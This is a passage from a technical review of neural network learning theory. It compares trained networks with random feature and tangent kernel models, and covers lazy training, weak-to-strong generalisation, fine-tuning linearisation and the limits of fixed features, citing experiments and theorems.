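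The calculation assumes a linear true score, so it also cannot explain how a network learns to draw faces. Earlier studies found that the network's architecture and a finite learning rate also hold back memorisation. Both are present in the U-Net, but gradient flow on random features has no finite step size and no convolutional structure. The linear growth with n is good evidence that slow directions delay copying in the U-Net too, but these experiments do not separate that cause from the other two. The experiments also used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while most diffusion models are trained with Adam. On synthetic data, Adam gave the same two time scales in far fewer steps.

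### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2024, Burns and colleagues described weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong student model trained only on a weaker teacher model's answers outperforms the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* reproduces the effect with two random feature models that differ only in width and training procedure. The teacher has m hidden units and the best possible output weights for the true target, so its only error comes from its limited width. The student is infinitely wide, starts at zero and follows gradient flow on the teacher's predictions until a chosen stopping time.

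The improvement is easiest to see for a target of total size 1 that lies in eigenfunctions with a single eigenvalue s. The teacher's cut-off ν solves the same equation as before, with m on the right-hand side. Its error is

z = ν/(s + ν) = z² + z(1 − z)

The teacher's prediction, averaged over the random first layer, is the target multiplied by 1 − z, and this shrinkage contributes z² to the error. The rest of the prediction is a random function that depends on the particular first layer and lies mostly in eigenfunctions with eigenvalues near ν. For a teacher error of 0.1, the shrinkage contributes 0.01 and the random function contributes 0.09.

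Gradient flow learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first, so if s is much larger than ν, there is a time when the student has learned the target's component but little of the teacher's random error. The student's error is then of order z², where z is the teacher's error. The paper proves that, under its formula, the student's error is never smaller than z² for any target, activation or stopping time. With unlimited training the student reproduces the teacher, so the advantage disappears.

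One example uses ReLU features on the sphere in d dimensions, with a target that is a degree-k spherical harmonic the features can represent. A teacher of width d^α with α > k has an error of order d^(−(α−k)), and a student stopped at a suitable time has an error of order d^(−2(α−k)). For a degree-2 target and a teacher of width d³, these errors are of order 1/d and 1/d². Simulations at d = 8, 16 and 28 agreed closely with the formulas. The student needs a training time of order d^(k+1) log d to learn the target. Its error stays of order d^(−2(α−k)) for stopping times up to about d^((α+k)/2 + 1), after which its advantage over the teacher shrinks, disappearing by about d^(α+1).

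When the target has several components, the student's improvement also depends on whether the teacher is wide enough to learn all of them. If it is, the student can improve on the teacher's error by a power of d for any target, but the improvement need not be quadratic. In one example, a teacher of width d⁵ learns a degree-2 target with a tiny degree-4 component. The teacher's error is of order d^(−3), and the best student reaches d^(−5) instead of the quadratic d^(−6), because by the time it has learned the small component it has also copied some of the teacher's error. If the teacher is too narrow to learn a component, the student cannot recover it. For example, with a teacher of width d³ and a degree-4 component of size 1/d, both errors are of order 1/d, so the student gains at most a constant factor.

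These results assume unlimited teacher labels, and for ReLU they also rely on the unproved Gaussian approximation mentioned earlier. The right stopping time depends on the target's degree, which is unknown in real tasks.

The paper describes several other proposed explanations of weak-to-strong generalisation. Some attribute the gain to differences between the directions that the teacher's and student's features represent well, and others to the student's performance on inputs that the teacher's labels do not cover. Under the early-stopping explanation, a student trained for too long should lose its advantage. In line with this, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that stopping early improved the student in convolutional networks with plenty of data. However, they attribute the gain to feature learning, so a benefit from early stopping is not enough to establish the mechanism described here.

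## Checking whether a trained network keeps its initial features

The image classifiers in the previous section improved much faster with compute than their linearised versions, so the initial kernel predicted their performance poorly. A network's width and scaling only suggest whether its features stay fixed. A direct check is to train the two simplified models alongside the network and compare their predictions with the network's.

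### Three runs from one starting point

1. Draw the starting weights θ₀ once and store them.
2. Train the network as usual.
3. Train the tangent model from θ₀, with the same loss, learning rates and order of examples. Automatic differentiation can compute ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀) without storing the gradient, so this run needs no kernel matrix.
4. Train the random feature version from θ₀, with everything frozen except the output weights.
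5. Compare the test errors and the predictions on inputs that none of the runs used for training.
6. Repeat at several widths and several output scales.

Step 3 avoids computing and inverting the kernel matrix, which takes the most computation in the usual comparison. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found that these operations limited the size of their experiments, whereas training the network took much less computation.

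Equal test errors are weak evidence, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. A better measure is the gap between the predictions as a fraction of what training changed:

D = ‖f_net − f_lin‖ / ‖f_net − f₀‖

f_net, f_lin and f₀ are the lists of test predictions of the trained network, the trained tangent model and the untrained network. D is 0 if the tangent model reproduces the network and 1 if it does no better than the untrained network. The same ratio works for the random feature version.

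Three internal measurements help to explain a large D:

- **Weights.** The relative change ‖W(T) − W(0)‖/‖W(0)‖ of the first-layer weights, where T is the end of training. The output weights don't matter here, because the network is linear in them.
- **Tangent kernel.** Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the distance between two Gram matrices K and K' as 1 − tr(KK')/(‖K‖ ‖K'‖), where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This distance ignores a change in overall size, so the ratio of the norms needs reporting too.
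- **Hidden-layer Gram matrix.** The same distance, applied to the inner products of the hidden units' responses. In the random feature model this matrix never changes.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that every finite-width network learns features to some degree, so what matters is how much they change. No general threshold separates a small change from a large one, and D is the better guide to whether a change matters.

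| Outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three models agree on test inputs | The random feature model is enough for this task |
| The network agrees with the tangent model but not with random features | The NTK description holds, and training the first layer matters |
| The network disagrees with the tangent model, and D shrinks with width | The NTK description is the right limit, but this network is too narrow for it |
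| D does not shrink with width | The scaling lets features move, or the learning rate or weight decay is breaking the match |
| D is large at the normal output scale and shrinks as the scale grows | The network is learning features at its normal scale |
| The network agrees with random features but not with the tangent model | Probably a mismatch in the settings, since the tangent model includes the random features |

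Agreement between two models on the training inputs is almost no evidence that a trained network has kept its initial features, because any two models that fit the data exactly agree there. In the earlier two-point example, the models agreed at both training points but gave 0.47 and 0.19 at a third point.

### Making a network lazy on purpose

The output scale in step 6 comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They ask how much the gradients ∇f change while the loss falls. For one small gradient step of size η on the loss L, the relative changes are

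loss: η‖∇L‖²/L

gradients of f: at most η‖∇L‖ ‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖

Training is lazy if the loss falls by a large fraction before the gradients change much. For the squared loss, ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖∇f‖ ‖f − y‖, and dividing the second line by the first gives the criterion

‖f(θ₀) − y‖ ‖∇²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1

up to a factor of 2. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still turn out to be lazy.

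Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio ‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖² is divided by α. If the initial output is zero, the product of this ratio and the initial error falls in proportion to 1/α for any model. If the initial output is not zero, the initial error eventually grows in proportion to α and cancels this decrease, so the scale test should subtract the untrained network's output. Dividing the loss by α² keeps the training time comparable.

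This argument does not depend on width. For example, suppose we train the two-weight model f = α(aw − 1) from a = w = 1 on a single target of 1. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal and stops at a = w = √(1 + 1/α), so the tangent kernel α²(a² + w²) grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α. The kernel doubles at α = 1 but grows by only 1% at α = 100, where the model is lazy despite having only two weights.

For a smooth model with zero starting output, Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, both the distance the weights move and the gap to the tangent model are of order 1/α. This holds without overparameterisation, but an underparameterised lazy model may settle in a local minimum. For one-hidden-layer networks with a factor c in front of the sum, the criterion's left-hand side is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mc). This bound goes to zero as the width m grows if c = 1/√m, but not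 if c = 1/m, the mean-field factor.

They then tested whether laziness is desirable. In one experiment, they trained a network of 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples to learn a target network with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. Raising the variance of the starting weights, which has the same effect as raising α, increased the test error until it levelled off at the tangent model's value.

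For image networks, they raised α from 1 to 10⁷ on VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR10. Accuracy dropped substantially and then reached a plateau. They also widened VGG-11 and a ResNet, another common convolutional design, and compared normal training with training at α = 10⁷:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
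| ResNet, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Fixed random features, from another study | not given | 84.2% |

These lazy networks did worse than fixed random features, so slow training explains part of the result. Neither fit the training set, even though both had far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning. In the VGG-11 tangent kernel, the largest 0.2% of the eigenvalues were about ten times the rest. They cite a linearised convolutional network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4% accuracy. The gaps of 28 and 34 points therefore overstate the value of learned features, but even the best fixed-feature result in the table is 5.5 points below the normal VGG-11.

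They also measured the share of ReLU units whose input had the same sign before and after training, averaged over test images. This takes little compute, and a value near 100% is strong evidence of lazy training in a ReLU network, because the tangent features change sharply only when a unit switches on or off.

### Widths and the phase diagram

Changing the width tests something else, namely where the network is heading as it grows. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, classify one-hidden-layer networks by the relative change of the first-layer weights as m → ∞. They allow any factor 1/A in front of the sum and any starting standard deviations β_a and β_w for the output and first-layer weights, with one learning rate for all weights. After rescaling, only two exponents matter:

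β_aβ_w/A ≈ m^(−γ) and β_a/β_w ≈ m^(−γ')

The first exponent describes how fast one unit's contribution to the output shrinks with width, and the second how small the output weights start relative to the first layer. The diagram has three regimes:

- **Linear:** γ < 1 or γ' > γ − 1. The relative change tends to zero.
- **Condensed:** γ > 1 and γ' < γ − 1. The relative change grows without limit, and the active units gather in a few directions.
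- **Critical:** the boundary between them. The relative change stays of order 1.

The boundary depends on how large an output the network can produce before its first layer moves much. At their starting size, m units can together produce an output of order m^(1−γ), which is enough to fit labels of order 1 if γ < 1. If γ > 1, the output weights have to grow. They can reach the size of the first-layer weights before the first layer moves much, which raises the possible output to order m^(1−γ+γ'). This is enough if γ' > γ − 1. Otherwise the first layer has to move substantially too.

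The second exponent also determines which kernel applies in the linear regime. At initialisation, the first layer's part of the kernel, K_w, is (β_a/β_w)² = m^(−2γ') times the output layer's part, K_a. So K_a dominates for γ' > 0, both parts matter for γ' = 0, and K_w dominates for γ' < 0.

| Initialisation, one learning rate | γ | γ' | Regime | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun or He (the usual standard parameterisation) | ½ | ½ | linear | K_a |
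| NTK | ½ | 0 | linear | K_a + K_w |
| Xavier | 1 | 0 | critical | changes |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0 | critical | changes |

Xavier initialisation is easy to misplace on the diagram. Its variance depends on the number of units on both sides of a weight matrix, so the first-layer weights also shrink as the network widens. Some papers use "Xavier" for an initialisation with first-layer variance 1/d, which belongs in the first row. Using different learning rates per layer also changes a network's position on the diagram. With the layerwise rates given earlier, the standard parameterisation behaves like the NTK row.

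To test a real network, Luo and colleagues plot the relative change against the width on logarithmic axes and measure the slope. They trained networks of 1,000 to 40,000 units on four one-dimensional training points, and the slope changed sign close to the predicted boundary. The movements calculated earlier imply slopes of −½ for the NTK parameterisation, −3/2 for the standard parameterisation with one rate and 0 for mean-field. A slope near zero at the largest widths that can be trained therefore suggests that no fixed kernel will emerge.

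The theorems cover general data, but the one for the condensed regime assumes that training reaches a small loss. The diagram also describes the limit of a family of networks with the training set held fixed, so a given network in the linear region can still be too narrow to behave linearly.

### Networks that leave the random feature model late

Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics*, studied one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with no factor in front of the sum, output weights that start at zero, and one learning rate for all weights. A network initialised this way follows its random feature version at first.

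A network can stop matching its random feature model during training when the random feature fit gives a few units large output weights. The first-layer weights of those units then start to move quickly and turn towards the target, while those of the other units stay nearly still. With a target of one hidden unit, unlimited data, d = 100 and m = 200, the loss curves of the network and the random feature model separated at about the time the random feature loss levelled off. In the end, only two of the network's 200 units contributed significantly.

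With 200 training examples and the same kind of target, the result depended on the width:

| Width m | Input dimension d | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | Stays close to the random feature model throughout |
| 150 | 19 | Leaves it, but the test error levels off soon afterwards |
| 30 | 19 | Leaves it, and the test error then improves substantially |

Comparing only the first part of training would have classed all three networks as random feature models. Any smooth network also stays near its tangent model for a short time, so an early match with that model is equally inconclusive. Stopping when the loss flattens can also mislead. In a four-million-step run with 100 units and a target spread over a circle of directions, the loss stayed almost constant for long stretches and dropped each time another unit became active.

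How sharply the network departs from its initial features depends on the target. When Ma and colleagues used a target built from a very large set of units, all the network's units changed smoothly and no small group dominated. With the mean-field factor, almost all units moved even for the single-unit target, and the test error did not clearly worsen at large width. All these targets are synthetic, so the widths in the table are weak evidence of the width at which the change would happen on real data.

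### Kernels and trained networks on images

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic early comparison for larger networks in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They trained networks on CIFAR10 with a small learning rate and no regularisation, and compared each with its tangent model and with the two infinite-width kernels. The "output layer only" kernel in the table is the deep counterpart of K_a. All figures are percentage test accuracies for the NTK parameterisation.

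| Architecture | One network | Ensemble of 64 networks | Tangent model, same width | Infinite-width NTK | Infinite width, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.1 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, flattened output | 60.7 | 71.3 | 55.8 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, averaged output | 80.6 | 85.2 | about 70 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The infinite-width kernel is a poor substitute for the tangent model in step 3. For the fully connected network, the kernel does almost 10 points better than the tangent model, a much larger gap than the one between the network and its tangent model. The kernel does better because it has no randomness from the starting weights, and averaging 64 networks also removes most of that randomness. So a kernel that outperforms a single network is not evidence that the network kept its features.

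The last row shows the slow training that Chizat and colleagues observed. The linearised network with averaged outputs was still below 90% training accuracy after more than ten million steps. When the tangent run has not finished fitting the training data, D should be computed at matched training times as well as at the end.

Lee and colleagues also found that, even at large width, a network stops matching its tangent model when trained with weight decay or with a learning rate above the tangent model's stability limit. Above that limit the tangent model diverges while the network can still train, so if only the tangent run diverges, the network is not following its tangent model. Lowering the learning rate below the limit to make the comparison work would test a different training procedure.

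The two infinite-width kernels are close to each other in every row. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that a kernel that ignores training gave prediction errors very close to those of the NTK. It also reports that adding a layer to a network and to its NTK did not change their errors in the same way. So a good test score for the NTK on a task does not show that the corresponding network behaves like the NTK during training.

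To measure when the match fails, Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20 on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 up to a chosen epoch (one pass through the training set), then replaced it with its tangent model and continued training that. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at the start. Tangent models introduced after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched the fully trained network. The tangent kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, then more slowly at a steady rate.

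Large learning rates do not explain all of this, because ordinary training beat linearised training even at a very low learning rate when both started within the first few epochs. Based on this experiment, the procedure can also include storing the weights at several epochs and building a tangent model from each. The initial features may be wrong for the task while those from epoch 30 are good enough to freeze. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) still describes practical networks as often far from the lazy limit.

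### Fine-tuning and small weight changes

A fixed kernel is more promising for fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained model on a new task, because the starting weights already encode useful features and usually change little. The kernel is computed from the pretrained network, and the random feature version retrains only the output layer. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders, the architecture of most language models. Whether it stays stable in a model of a given size has to be measured.

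Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, justify using the initial kernel for LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on the grounds that the mean drift stayed below 0.011 in every group of weights. But small weight changes are weak evidence that a network has kept its initial features. If d = 10,000 in the one-hidden-layer network, each w_j starts with a length of about 100. Moving every w_j by 1 along the same direction u is a relative change of only 1%, but it shifts w_j·u by one standard deviation in every unit. If u is the direction that matters for the task, the features have changed a great deal.

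Many small weight changes can also add up when they are less closely aligned. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) compares one-hidden-layer networks at infinite width with networks whose width is proportional to the number of examples. At infinite width, the small weight changes don't alter the distance between the classes in the hidden layer, but at proportional width they shift it by a finite amount.

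Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the tangent kernel directly while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, a method that trains only small low-rank corrections to the weight matrices. The cosine similarity between the current and initial kernels, which is 1 minus the distance defined above, stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's norm changed. They prove that training then follows the dynamics of the initial kernel with time rescaled, plus a perturbation. For a cosine of 0.99, the bound on the perturbation is 14% of the product of the initial kernel's norm and the size of the loss gradient.

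A few large eigenvalues can dominate the cosine and hide changes in the small ones. In the earlier comparison, the two inputs 0.1 radian apart had random feature eigenvalues of 0.9976 and 0.0024. If the smaller eigenvalue grew fifty-fold, training would separate the two inputs fifty times as fast, but the cosine would still be 0.993. This is a practical concern for language models, since Kowsher and Chen found that only about 1.5 to 5 directions carry most of the weight in the kernels they measured. Comparing the product of each kernel with the vector of current errors helps, because this product determines how the outputs change.

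Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared predictions directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA and a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. These are their results on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative:

| Strength of the pull | Distance of weights from start | Distance of outputs from tangent model | Accuracy |
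|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger pull brings the model closer to its linearisation. This holds for the strongest settings, but raising the strength from 0 to 1 widened the gap between the two models, even though the weights moved almost five times less. Without the pull, the divergence between the models' predicted probabilities was 0.54, about the same as between predictions of 99% and 55%. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence fell from 0.21 without the pull to 0.11 at the strongest setting, but accuracy also fell, from 79.7% to 74.6%.

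## Recognising tasks that fixed features cannot learn

The checks above all require training the network, but it is sometimes clear from the task in advance that neither simplified model will be enough. The random feature model and the tangent model both fix their features before any labels are available. If the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input space, hardly any of these features point along them. A network that trains its first layer can align its units with those directions.

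### A single ReLU neuron

Suppose the inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates and the target is the linear function u·x, where u has length 1. A model with m random linear features w_j·x can only produce functions v·x with v in the span of the w_j. If m = d/2, on average half of u's squared length lies outside this span. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that for m ≤ d/2 the mean squared error is at least ¼, with probability exponentially close to 1, whatever the output weights.

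With a linear target, d features remove the problem. Their main theorem concerns a nonlinear target, the single neuron max(0, w*·x + b*), where w* has length d². The features can be any functions of moderate size applied to a random linear transformation of the input, which includes the units of randomly initialised networks of any depth. For every w* there is a b* such that, with high probability, a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires

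m · max_j |a_j| ≥ e^(cd)/(48d²)

for some constant c > 0. Here the a_j multiply the features directly, with no factor in front of the sum. Either the width or the largest output weight must therefore grow exponentially with d. A second version of the theorem covers the tangent model too, but only guarantees that some hard w* exists.

The exponential in the bound comes from rapid waves such as cos(w*·x). Two waves of this kind with random directions have a correlation of order e^(−d⁴), so there are enormously many almost uncorrelated waves. A feature chosen without knowledge of w* can't correlate noticeably with more than a few of them. The correlation between a weighted sum of features and the wave is at most m · max_j |a_j| times an exponentially small number, which is why the bound involves this product. Neurons with the same w* and different values of b* add up to such a wave over the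 range where w*·x usually falls. If random features could fit all these neurons with a small m · max_j |a_j|, they could also fit the wave, so there must be at least one b* for which they can't.

Gradient descent easily trains one neuron to match another, so random features cannot fully explain why training works. But the theorem only rules out very precise fits. For d = 100 and b* = 0, the target's mean square is d⁴/2 = 50 million, and an error of 1/50 is less than a billionth of that. Results on polynomial targets are more informative about ordinary levels of accuracy.

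### Quadratic targets

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares the two models with full training on targets of the form x·Bx plus a constant, where B is a symmetric d × d matrix. The inputs are again standard normal, the activation is quadratic, and the data is unlimited. The paper's tangent model has only the first-layer features.

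Write ρ = m/d and T = (tr B)²/(d‖B‖²), where tr B is the sum of the eigenvalues λ_i of B and ‖B‖² the sum of their squares. T lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when B is a multiple of the identity. For large d and ρ ≤ 1, the errors as shares of the target's variance are:

- Random features: 1 − ρT/(1 + ρ)
- Tangent model: (1 − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ)T
- Fully trained network: 1 − (λ₁² + … + λ_m²)/‖B‖², with the largest eigenvalues first

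The formulas differ because the models can build different matrices. Random features can only form sums Σ_j a_j w_jw_jᵀ, which have m adjustable numbers to fit about d²/2 coefficients, and in effect they match only the part of B proportional to the identity. The tangent model can match all of B except the part that acts entirely at right angles to every w_j, which disappears once m reaches d. The trained network learns the w_j as well, and it captures the m most important eigenvectors of B.

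Suppose that d = 100 and that B has ten eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so T = 0.1:

| Width m | Random features | Tangent model | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

As long as m stays proportional to d, the random feature model's error never falls below 1 − T = 0.9, however wide the model becomes. This is because of the distribution from which the first-layer weights w_j are drawn. If they came from a normal distribution with covariance proportional to B, the error would be T/(T + ρ), which is 0.09 at m = 100. But drawing the weights that way requires knowing the ten directions beforehand.

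The result for the trained network assumes that B has no negative eigenvalues and that the output weights stay at 1. Under these assumptions, stochastic gradient descent with tiny steps, using each example once, reaches the lowest error possible at that width, but the theorem does not bound the training time. Simulations with d = 450 agreed closely with all three formulas. For quadratic targets, the tangent model has a higher error than the trained network only when m < d, so a gap at larger widths requires higher-degree targets.

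### The degree each model reaches

In Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, the targets can be any function and the inputs lie on high-dimensional spheres. When all input directions have equal variance, the results reduce to a rule about powers of d:

- **Limited data, infinite width.** If n is well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel regression learns the part of the target with degree up to ℓ and nothing of the rest.
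- **Limited width, unlimited data.** If m is well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the random feature model reaches degree ℓ and the tangent model reaches degree ℓ + 1.

There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! independent polynomials of degree ℓ. Both kernels treat all directions alike, so they have to learn all of these polynomials together even if the target uses only one. Ghorbani and colleagues conjecture that when both m and n are limited, the highest degree that can be learned is the lower of the two degrees that m and n would each allow alone.

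For example, let d = 100, m = 2,000 and n = 50,000. The width m lies between d = 100 and d² = 10,000, which allows degree 1 for random features and degree 2 for the tangent model. The number of examples n lies between d² = 10,000 and d³ = 1,000,000, which allows degree 2 for both. So the random feature model learns only linear functions because of its width, and the tangent model learns quadratic ones.

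How much this matters depends on the target. Let z = u·x be the input's component along a single direction u. The neuron max(0, z) has a variance of 0.341, of which 0.250 comes from its linear part, 0.080 from its quadratic part and 0.011 from higher-degree parts.

| Target | Share of variance left by random features | Share left by the tangent model |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | 27% | 3% |
| z³ − 3z | 100% | 100% |

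The cubic has no linear or quadratic part, so both models predict it no better than a constant does. Adding hidden units won't help the tangent model here, because it needs well over a million examples. These figures are rough because they assume the limiting rule holds exactly in 100 dimensions.

The data contain enough information to learn the cubic. The label z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, which happens for about 2.3% of normally distributed inputs, or 1,140 of the 50,000. The average of these inputs has a cosine of about 0.99 with u. Even with 1,000 examples in total, the cosine is typically about 0.75. Once a model has found u, it only has to fit a function of one variable. The ReLU neuron is just as easy for a model that can adapt. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that training one hidden neuron takes about d log d examples, or roughly 460 here, up to a constant.

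### More data and early stopping

Theorem 3.4 of E and colleagues gives a related limit that holds at every stopping time. It covers targets that are weighted averages of ReLU neurons, with a norm of at most Q that measures the size of the weights. For any training inputs and any starting weights, there is a target in this class on which the random feature model's root-mean-square error is at least

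κQ / (d (n + 1)^(1/d))

where κ is an absolute constant. In 100 dimensions, halving this bound takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples, or about 10³⁰.

The proof uses the fact that, at any time during training, the learned function is a combination of n + 1 fixed functions, which are the network's initial output and the kernel centred on each of the n training inputs. An older lemma shows that no n + 1 fixed functions can approximate the whole class better than this. The argument only requires that the labels don't affect K_a, so it also applies to the tangent model. E and colleagues extend it to fully trained networks in the setting where their Theorem 3.3 shows that the networks stay close to the random feature model.

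By contrast, they cite a proof that a suitably regularised network has an error of order Q/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for every target in the class. The proof does not show that gradient descent finds this network.

The factor 1/d makes the lower bound small even with one example. If κ were 1 and d were 100, the bound would fall from 0.0099Q at one example to 0.0087Q at a million. Theorem 3.4 therefore rules out high accuracy on the worst target in the class, but allows an error of 1% of Q. It is best used to show how slowly the error shrinks, while the degree rule is better for estimating the size of the error on a particular target.

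### Inputs with a few dominant directions

Kernels often do well on images, which seems to contradict these results. In the 2020 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the shape of the data. In their model, d₀ of the d input directions have variance r² and the others have variance 1, and the target depends only on the d₀ directions. The degree rule still holds, but with d replaced by the effective dimension

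d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

In the example with d = 100, suppose ten directions have variance 10, so that d_eff is 10. The width of 2,000 now lies between 10³ and 10⁴, so random features reach degree 3 and the tangent model reaches degree 4. With 50,000 examples, between 10⁴ and 10⁵, kernel regression also reaches degree 4. Both models can therefore learn a cubic in one of the dominant directions, which neither could do when all directions had the same variance.

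How well a neural network can approximate such targets depends only on d₀, not on r. Its advantage over the tangent model therefore shrinks as r grows, and disappears in this theory when d/r² falls to d₀. This comparison assumes the network has the best possible weights, and the theorem does not show that training finds them.

The tangent model's advantage over random features also depends on comparing them at equal width. Reaching degree 4 takes about 10,000 random features, or about 1,000 hidden units in the tangent model. Those 1,000 units have 100,000 trainable weights, but only about 10,000 of the weights matter, because only about d_eff directions count for each unit. Random features therefore do better here at an equal number of trainable weights. Simulations with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16 showed the same ordering, with the trained network well ahead of both.

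Ghorbani and colleagues tested the explanation on FashionMNIST, 60,000 clothing images with 784 pixels each. Most of the variance in these images is in their low-frequency components, the broad patterns of light and dark. On the original images, random features, the tangent model, their infinite-width kernels and a trained network all had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the high-frequency components of the training and test images, which spread the variance more evenly. All the fixed-feature methods quickly lost accuracy, while the trained network lost much less.

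These results suggest two checks that require no network. The eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix show whether a few directions account for most of the variance. Linear and quadratic fits show how much of the target low-degree polynomials can capture. If many directions have similar variance and the quadratic fit leaves a large error that more data do not reduce, fixed features probably can't learn the rest of the target, unless the remaining error is label noise. The checks are less decisive when a few directions account for most of the variance, since the target may depend on the other directions.

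### One large gradient step

Brief training of the first layer can be enough to escape these limits. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) study a target that depends on one direction u, and let m, n and d grow in proportion. In this regime, the initial NTK and a broad class of other kernels cannot beat the best linear fit, the same limit described earlier for random features. They then take a single gradient step on the first layer and fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

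Their output weights start with variance 1/m, so that the initial output is close to zero. The step changes the weights of every hidden unit in approximately the same direction:

w_j → w_j + η μ₁ a_j · (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i

As before, μ₁ = E[zσ(z)] is the coefficient of the activation's linear part. If the target has a linear part, the label-weighted average of the inputs points towards u, with random error of order √(d/n).

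With a learning rate η of order 1, a gradient step moves each unit by only about 1/√m. The step lowers the test error at any ratio of n, m and d, but the improvement vanishes as m/d grows. The error also stays above that of the best linear fit, because Gaussian equivalence still holds for the trained features.

With η of order √m, each w_j moves by an amount comparable to its own length. Its response then becomes σ(κz + ξ), where κ depends on a_j and ξ is the random contribution of the starting weights. Averaging over many units with similar κ removes ξ and leaves a smooth function of z alone:

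g_κ(z) = E[σ(κz + ξ)]

The features can now express a nonlinear function of the one relevant direction. If the target and the activation are both erf, g_κ equals the target at κ = √3, and the test error falls like d/n. If both are tanh, the error is lower than that of the best linear fit once n/d is large enough.

Ba and colleagues stress that one step is enough only for certain pairs of activation and target. The first step learns nothing useful about targets such as z², because the average of y_i x_i tends to zero. The proof also needs fresh data, because the trained weights would depend on any reused examples.

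### When feature learning sets in

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study how many examples a network needs to find such directions. They run gradient descent on the first layer of a network with the mean-field factor 1/m, keep the width fixed, and let n and d grow at a fixed ratio n/d.

A direction is easy if some function of the label is correlated with the input along it, and hard otherwise. The cubic z³ − 3z has an easy direction, because the indicator of labels above 2 is correlated with z. The direction of z² is hard, because z and −z always have the same label. A target can have both kinds. For a typical symmetric function of two projections z₁ and z₂, the direction of z₁ + z₂ is easy and that of z₁ − z₂ is hard.

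Under suitable conditions on the width, step size and activation, a fixed number of gradient steps finds the easy directions at any ratio n/d. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of steps finds the hard ones in the limit. Instead, the network reaches a region where the gradient is small. If n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian there (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions, so moving along those directions can lower the loss. Below the threshold, no eigenvector of the Hessian overlaps with them.

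For the target z² and one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, the predicted threshold is n/d ≈ 6.0. Simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000 agreed with it. At d = 100, the threshold corresponds to 600 examples, whereas a fixed kernel needs well over 10,000. Feature learning is still far from optimal here, since the best known algorithm needs only n/d = ½. Starting the neuron from that algorithm's estimate cut the number of examples required by a factor of about five.

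A short training run can make a learnable task look impossible, because the test loss can start to fall later than the training loss. At d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value until the neuron found the right direction. This delay, known as grokking, grows as n/d approaches the threshold from above. The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The simulations support the hypothesis that the Hessian determines the later stages of training, but this is unproven. The threshold depends on the loss, activation, step size and initialisation, so 6.0 is not a general constant.

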